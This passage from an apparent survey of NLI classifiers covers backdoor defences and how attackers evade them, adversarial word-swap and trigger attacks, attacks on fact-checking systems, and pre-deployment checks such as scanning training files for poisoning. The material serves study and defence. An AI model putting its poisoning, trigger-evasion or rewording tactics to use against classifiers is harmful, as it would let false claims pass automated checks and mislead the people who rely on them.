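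The honeypot is sensitive to its settings. On film reviews, it needs time to learn the trigger before the main model starts training. The attack succeeded every time when the honeypot had 200 steps to do this, but only 8.6% of the time when it had 400. Halving the threshold of 0.1 raised the attack's success rate from 6.5% to 34.6%, while raising the threshold to 0.8 cut ordinary accuracy to 67.1%. Tang and colleagues also tried to evade the honeypot by poisoning fewer examples, leaving half of the poisoned labels correct, or showing only part of the trigger during training. An attack combining all three methods succeeded 24.9% of the time.

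Neither group tested NLI; their evidence comes from reviews, offensive language and news topics. SNLI may be harder to defend in this way. Both methods assume that a small model learns the trigger but little of the real task. On SNLI, even fastText labels 67% of the test pairs correctly without the premise, so a small model would be confident about many clean examples. If its average loss were 0.5, the honeypot would drop every example whose label it gave a probability above about 95%. The dropped examples would probably include most of the 1,784 contradictions with "nobody is". Dropping them might weaken an unwanted shortcut, lower ordinary accuracy, or both.

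Du and colleagues' quotation mark trigger would be a good first test. A small model can learn it easily, and the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, so the defender wouldn't need to account for wrong labels.

### Adding examples that fooled the model

Adding attacked examples to the training data requires no second model or new loss function. It often works very well against the same attack. RoBERTa, for example, learned to resist nearly all of LogicAttack's arguments. But the gains may not carry over to a slightly different attack. Naik and colleagues' retrained model improved only on the exact phrase it had seen in training.

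Training on ANLI, whose examples are more varied, lowered BERT's scores on SNLI and MNLI by less than one point and did not lower RoBERTa's. The drawback is instead that ANLI's hypotheses contain their own clues to the correct label, so some of the gain from this training may come from new shortcuts.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, replaced the human writers with language models. Their system repeats five steps:

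1. It takes a premise and a label, and finds similar SNLI examples with all three labels.
2. It shows these to Llama 4 Scout, which writes a new hypothesis for the label. After seeing examples about an older man with orange juice in a coffee shop, Llama wrote the contradiction "The coffee shop is empty."
3. It keeps the new pair only if the target model, RoBERTa-base, gets it wrong.
4. Three other language models label the pair, and it survives only if all three choose the intended label.
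5. The target model trains on the surviving pairs, mixed with ordinary SNLI pairs.

Each way of finding similar examples produced about 30,000 candidates, of which roughly 6,000 to 6,600 passed the check. Using three judges instead of one reduced the number of accepted pairs from 16,147 to 6,438, but raised RoBERTa's score on SNLI after training from 91.0% to 92.1%. The two extra judges rejected 60% of the pairs that the first had accepted, which suggests that this kind of search can collect many bad labels.

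| RoBERTa-base | SNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| After training on GNLI, about 685,000 synthetic pairs | 89.42% | 77.07% | 57.61% |
| After VAULT, best version | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |

The starting scores on ANLI and MNLI can't be right as labelled. The starting model is a public RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, the larger RoBERTa trained on the same dataset scored 86% on MNLI and between 28% and 43% on ANLI's three rounds. A score of 75% on ANLI would put a small model that never trained on ANLI above GPT-4o, which averaged 71% in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test. The three T5 models in Kazoom and colleagues' own results also scored higher on MNLI than on ANLI, with the largest scoring 91.77% on MNLI and 57.87% on ANLI.

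Swapping the two columns would restore the usual order, but the model would then start at 54.67% on ANLI, still well above the larger RoBERTa. Kazoom and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the headline 17-point gain on MNLI is not good evidence that VAULT improves performance on new kinds of text.

The gain on SNLI is more plausible, but it is measured against a weak baseline. An ordinary BERT scored 90.5% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, two points above VAULT's starting model, so perhaps half of the four-point gain only made up for poor training. Even the unchecked pairs raised the score to 91.7%.

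The paper is also inconsistent about the best mixture, which it defines in one place as four new pairs for each original pair and in another as the reverse. It describes the system as fully automated but in one place attributes the final selection to "human validation".

The new hypotheses average 16 to 17 words, about twice the length of SNLI's. Length would become another clue to the label if one label were more common among the surviving pairs. Kazoom and colleagues did not test the retrained model against word swaps, so their results do not show whether VAULT makes a model harder to attack.

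## What a benchmark score tells someone who uses the classifier

People use classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI to check summaries, verify claims and sort documents. A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a classifier does these jobs well. For example, a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored only 61.3% at telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones, where guessing would score 50%.

### Where people use these classifiers

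That result comes from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*. The RoBERTa model read a whole document as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis. Laban and colleagues got better results by splitting both into sentences:

1. An NLI model scores every summary sentence against every document sentence.
2. For each summary sentence, the method keeps the highest entailment score, which represents the strongest support in the document.
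3. It averages these scores over the summary.

In one example, the best scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Nothing in the document supported the last sentence, but an NLI model given the full document and summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Over six datasets, the sentence method had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, and a version that learns from all the scores reached 74.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accurate summaries that pass and the share of inaccurate ones that fail.

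Automatic summarisers wrote the summaries, so this also tests how well the classifier flags unsupported statements that language models make. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions entailment models among the methods for reducing such errors.

Automated fact-checking works similarly. A system finds a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence and predicts a verdict (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*). FEVER's verdicts, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

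An NLI model can also sort text into categories it never saw in training. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) proposed treating this as entailment. The text is the premise, each category becomes a hypothesis such as "This text is about sport," and the model chooses the category with the highest entailment score. According to *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a widely used tool for this still relies on a model trained on MNLI, but better options now exist. Aarab tested 38 models on 22 datasets. The best NLI model averaged an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the best general language model and 0.72 for the best reranker, a model built to sort search results by relevance. The language models had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Aarab left SNLI out of the training data for the new NLI models because of concerns about its quality and label bias.

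An attacker can reach different text in each use:

| Use | Premise | Hypothesis | Text an outsider might control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a summary | Source document | Summary | The document |
| Verifying a claim | Retrieved evidence | Claim | The claim, and sometimes the evidence |
| Flagging a language model's statements | Source given to the model | Statement | The source |
| Sorting text | Text to sort | Description of a category | The text |

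Most attacks on SNLI and MNLI change the hypothesis, so they are most relevant to claim checking. In the other uses, an outsider mainly controls the premise, and swapping words there reduced BERT's performance less than swapping words in the hypothesis.

### Attacks on fact-checking systems

Liu and colleagues' survey lists 53 attacks on fact-checking systems: 38 change or invent claims, 13 tamper with evidence and two create new pairs of claims and evidence. Published defences address only 13 of the 53 attacks.

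One of the pair attacks tests whether a system uses the evidence. For example, the claim "The bridge opened in 1932" has evidence that supports it, and the attack adds a second claim and matching evidence that both say 1936. Each claim is supported by one piece of evidence and contradicted by the other, so a program that uses only the claim gets exactly two of the four combinations right. The survey reports that accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to below 60%, on a set built this way from FEVER. A Chinese version of DeBERTa scored 86.7% on an ordinary Chinese fact-checking dataset and 57.8% on pairs written by GPT-4.

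Other attacks work before the classifier runs. When FEVER claims were rewritten in a chatty style, one search component found 72.2% of the relevant documents, down from 90%. An attacker can also publish false evidence, and verdicts get worse as the amount grows. If a fabricated article supports a claim, a classifier that answers "supported" has inferred correctly, so none of the defences in the previous section would help.

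The problem persists with language models. The survey describes a test of BERT, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma on claims with 17 kinds of small edit, and all four models were vulnerable. Typing errors and added statements that are always true were among the most damaging edits. Abouzaid and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with TextFooler and three other methods on FEVER and three question-answering datasets. One of their defences rejects an input when the model is unusually uncertain about the first word of its answer. The largest reduction in attack success they report is 62%, from a combination of three defences, and the figure for FEVER may be lower.

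These experiments used research systems and public datasets. We can mostly only infer how their results apply to a live service, which may limit repeated attempts or have staff review verdicts. The inference is weaker still for summary checking and text sorting, because the tests by Laban and colleagues and by Aarab measured ordinary performance with no attacker.

### What held-out accuracy measures

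Held-out accuracy is the share of test pairs the model labels correctly, where the test pairs come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. It estimates the probability that the model's answer f(p, h) matches the correct label y for a new pair from that source. With 10,000 test pairs and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Three other quantities also matter to a user, and none of them can be derived from held-out accuracy.

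| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other data | Probability that f(p, h) = y for pairs from the user's own source | RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI: 92.6% on SNLI, 66.4% on FEVER |
| Worst-case accuracy | Probability that f(p, h′) = y for every edit h′ that an attacker could make | BERT on SNLI: 89.4% before TextFooler, 4.0% after, with some labels in doubt |
| Behaviour under a trigger | Probability that f gives the attacker's label when h contains the trigger | Poisoned DistilBERT on MNLI: ordinary accuracy of 82%, but always "entailment" after a quotation mark |

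The FEVER figure is from Stacey and colleagues. Even models with the same design can differ in this way. *UNMASK* retrained BERT to rely less on shortcuts, which raised its HANS score by 12.6 points while its MNLI accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the original.

Benchmarks also have roughly equal numbers of each label, which is rare in real data. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues used, the share of accurate summaries ranged from 6.6% to 90.6%. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 74.4% of accurate summaries and 74.4% of inaccurate ones. If 906 of 1,000 summaries are accurate, it flags 70 of the 94 inaccurate ones and 232 accurate ones, so only 23% of its warnings are right. If 66 are accurate, 98% of its warnings are right.

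### Two fact-checkers with the same accuracy

In Stacey and colleagues' tests, DeBERTa-base and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied on SNLI, but DeBERTa scored 63.7% on FEVER and Gemini scored 71.6%. A service that checked 10,000 FEVER-like claims a day would get about 790 more wrong verdicts a day from DeBERTa than from Gemini.

Equal accuracy on the service's own claims would not make two models equally safe either. Suppose a service publishes any claim that its classifier calls "supported" and sends the rest to staff. It tests two classifiers on 500 true and 500 false claims, with these invented results:

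| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| True claims sent to staff | 80 | 20 |
| False claims published | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that at least one of 20 versions of a false claim gets through | 56% | 97% |

B publishes four times as many false claims, while A gives the staff more work. The last row covers an attacker who keeps rewording a false claim until the service accepts it. Each rewording has a 4% chance of success with A and a 16% chance with B, so the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰ for A and 1 − 0.84²⁰ for B. This assumes the attempts are independent. Rewordings of one claim would often fail together, which lowers the chance, but an attacker who can see the model's probabilities would choose rewordings that are more likely to succeed.

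Although A looks safer on these numbers, it might still have 90% accuracy if it had been trained on a poisoned dataset. An attacker who knew the trigger could then get nearly every false claim published on the first attempt.

### Pairs on which people disagree

All these measures assume that each pair has one correct label. In an example from *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the premise is that technological advances generally come in waves, and the hypothesis is "Advances in electronics come in waves." Of 100 people, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and one contradiction.

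*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether such splits are just carelessness. Fifty people rated each of about 500 pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. If people share one view and make random errors, the ratings should form a single cluster. For 20% of the pairs, the ratings had a substantial second cluster, and models with more than one cluster generally predicted other people's ratings at least as well as models with one.

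They also converted the ratings back into three labels and compared them with a BERT model's answers. On the MNLI pairs, the model's answers matched 82% of the original labels but only 69% of the new ones. The sample was only about 100 pairs and the conversion was rough, but the comparison suggests how much a score can depend on who labels the test.

In a separate experiment with sentences from Wikipedia, ratings varied more when people read a whole paragraph than when they read one sentence. Fatigue may explain some of the increase.

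The largest collection of votes is ChaosNLI, from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). It contains 100 new votes for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MNLI development pairs on which only three of the original five votes matched the official label. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 people chose neutral.

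These changes affect 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MNLI's matched set. A model that always gave the most popular answer would therefore score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MNLI. The best encoder in Stacey and colleagues' tests already scores 93% on SNLI, so further gains may partly reflect learning the original annotators' quirks.

Later work found that people disagree even about pairs that have an official label. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had five people label 225 SNLI pairs that were officially neutral. All five agreed on only 105 pairs, and the majority chose entailment on 31. People were still fairly confident when they disagreed, averaging 4.7 out of 6 on pairs that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs. Replacing the caption with the original photo did not clearly reduce the disagreement. Riedler and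 colleagues chose pairs whose labels were likely to change when people saw the photo, so people probably disagree less on SNLI as a whole.

It is hard to tell in advance which pairs people will disagree about. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) found that words such as "not", "every" and "most" explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement in ChaosNLI. A user therefore can't avoid disputed pairs just by leaving out sentences with complicated logic.

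Disagreement among annotators also weakens claims about attacks. One SNLI premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." The official label is entailment, but the 100 new votes split evenly between entailment and neutral. An edit that changes a model's answer from entailment to neutral counts as a successful attack, even though half of the votes on the unedited pair were for neutral.

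Attacks may also succeed more often on disputed pairs, because models tend to get these pairs wrong and may be close to changing their answer. Reporting success separately for unanimous and split pairs would test this. But only about 15% of SNLI's development pairs had a three-to-two or similar vote, so disputes that existed before the attack can't explain most of BERT's fall from 89% to 4%. Disputes created by the edit are a bigger problem, and to find them, annotators would have to vote again on the edited pairs.

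### Whether the models failed to learn inference

The models may have failed because they learned the habits of the people who wrote the datasets instead of inference. The best evidence is their mistakes on pairs with a clear right answer, such as a false hypothesis with "joyously" added or a hypothesis that swaps who visited whom.

*UNMASK* tests this more directly. One language model proposed patterns that might predict a label in MNLI, such as a negation in the hypothesis. A second removed each pattern from a set of sentence pairs without changing the relation between the sentences, and a third checked the result. If the classifier then gave the associated label a lower probability, it had been using the pattern. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa used six. In a check of 100 edited pairs, 94 still had the correct label. The same procedure found no such patterns in BERT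 models trained to judge the sentiment of reviews, so it doesn't find shortcuts in every classifier. However, some edits removed several patterns at once, which may exaggerate the effect of each.

The other explanation is that the models learned a good deal about inference, but researchers tested them on an unrepresentative sample of pairs and on text no ordinary user would write. ChaosNLI is strong evidence that the sample was unrepresentative. It includes 1,514 SNLI pairs, the 15% of the development set that divided the original annotators. By the original labels, RoBERTa-large got about 380 of these pairs wrong. Its overall accuracy of 92.6% implies about 730 mistakes on the full development set, so roughly half of its mistakes are on these pairs. The same calculation for MNLI puts 520 of about 900 mistakes on the pairs in ChaosNLI.

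NLI training also teaches models something useful. In Aarab's text-sorting tests, DeBERTa-v3-large's average F1 rose from 0.27 before NLI training to 0.60 afterwards, with no training on the categories. NLI models that scored higher on inference tests also tended to sort text better. Some apparent failures come from unsuitable input. Laban and colleagues found that one MNLI model scored 56.4% on summary checking when given whole texts and 70.3% when given single sentences, without any retraining.

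Both explanations are partly right. Shortcuts alone can't explain how well the models transfer to new tasks, but the models don't rely on inference alone either, since a stray adverb can change their answers. Failures on strange input matter for a service that is open to the public, because an attacker will send whatever works. For a company that sorts its own documents, poor results on nonsense sentences matter much less than performance on its own text, which can vary widely. *LIME* (2022) links the uneven results of entailment-based classifiers across subjects to their reliance on word patterns, and the best NLI model in Aarab's tests scored 0.90 on sentiment but only 0.42 on emotion.

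### Checks to run before relying on a classifier

Each of these checks targets a particular attack or weakness:

| Check | Warning sign | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Have several people label a few hundred pairs from the service's own data | Many errors on pairs where the people agree | Poor performance on new data |
| Replace each premise with an unrelated one | The answer stays "entailment" or "contradiction" | Reliance on giveaway words in the hypothesis |
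| Test each claim with evidence for it and evidence against it | The verdict is the same both times | Claims that the model judges without the evidence |
| Add "cats" to neutral hypotheses and "joyously" to contradictions | The answer changes | Universal triggers |
| Swap subject and object, as in the doctors and the lawyer | The answer is still "entailment" | Reliance on word overlap |
| Run a word-swap and a misspelling attack, and have people label the successes | The answer changes but the people's label doesn't | Attacks on single pairs |
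| Insert invisible characters and look-alike letters | The answer changes | Edits that human readers can't see |
| Compare the training file with the official release, and count words and punctuation marks that nearly always have one label | Altered pairs, or a frequent mark with no connection to its label | Poisoned training data |

For the first check, the user should count false approvals and false alarms separately, using the proportions of true and false claims the service receives. The user should also keep a separate count of pairs that labellers disagree on, because a service may want to send these to a person whatever the classifier answers.

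Three hundred pairs are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen pairs, its true error rate could still be about 1%. An attacker needs only one pair that works, so the word-swap test should search for damaging edits instead of trying random ones.

Testing on ordinary pairs will not reveal an unknown trigger, however many pairs are used. Comparing training files helps only users who have them, and many people download a model that is already trained. They can train a replacement on the official data, or have a person review any verdict where a mistake would have serious consequences.
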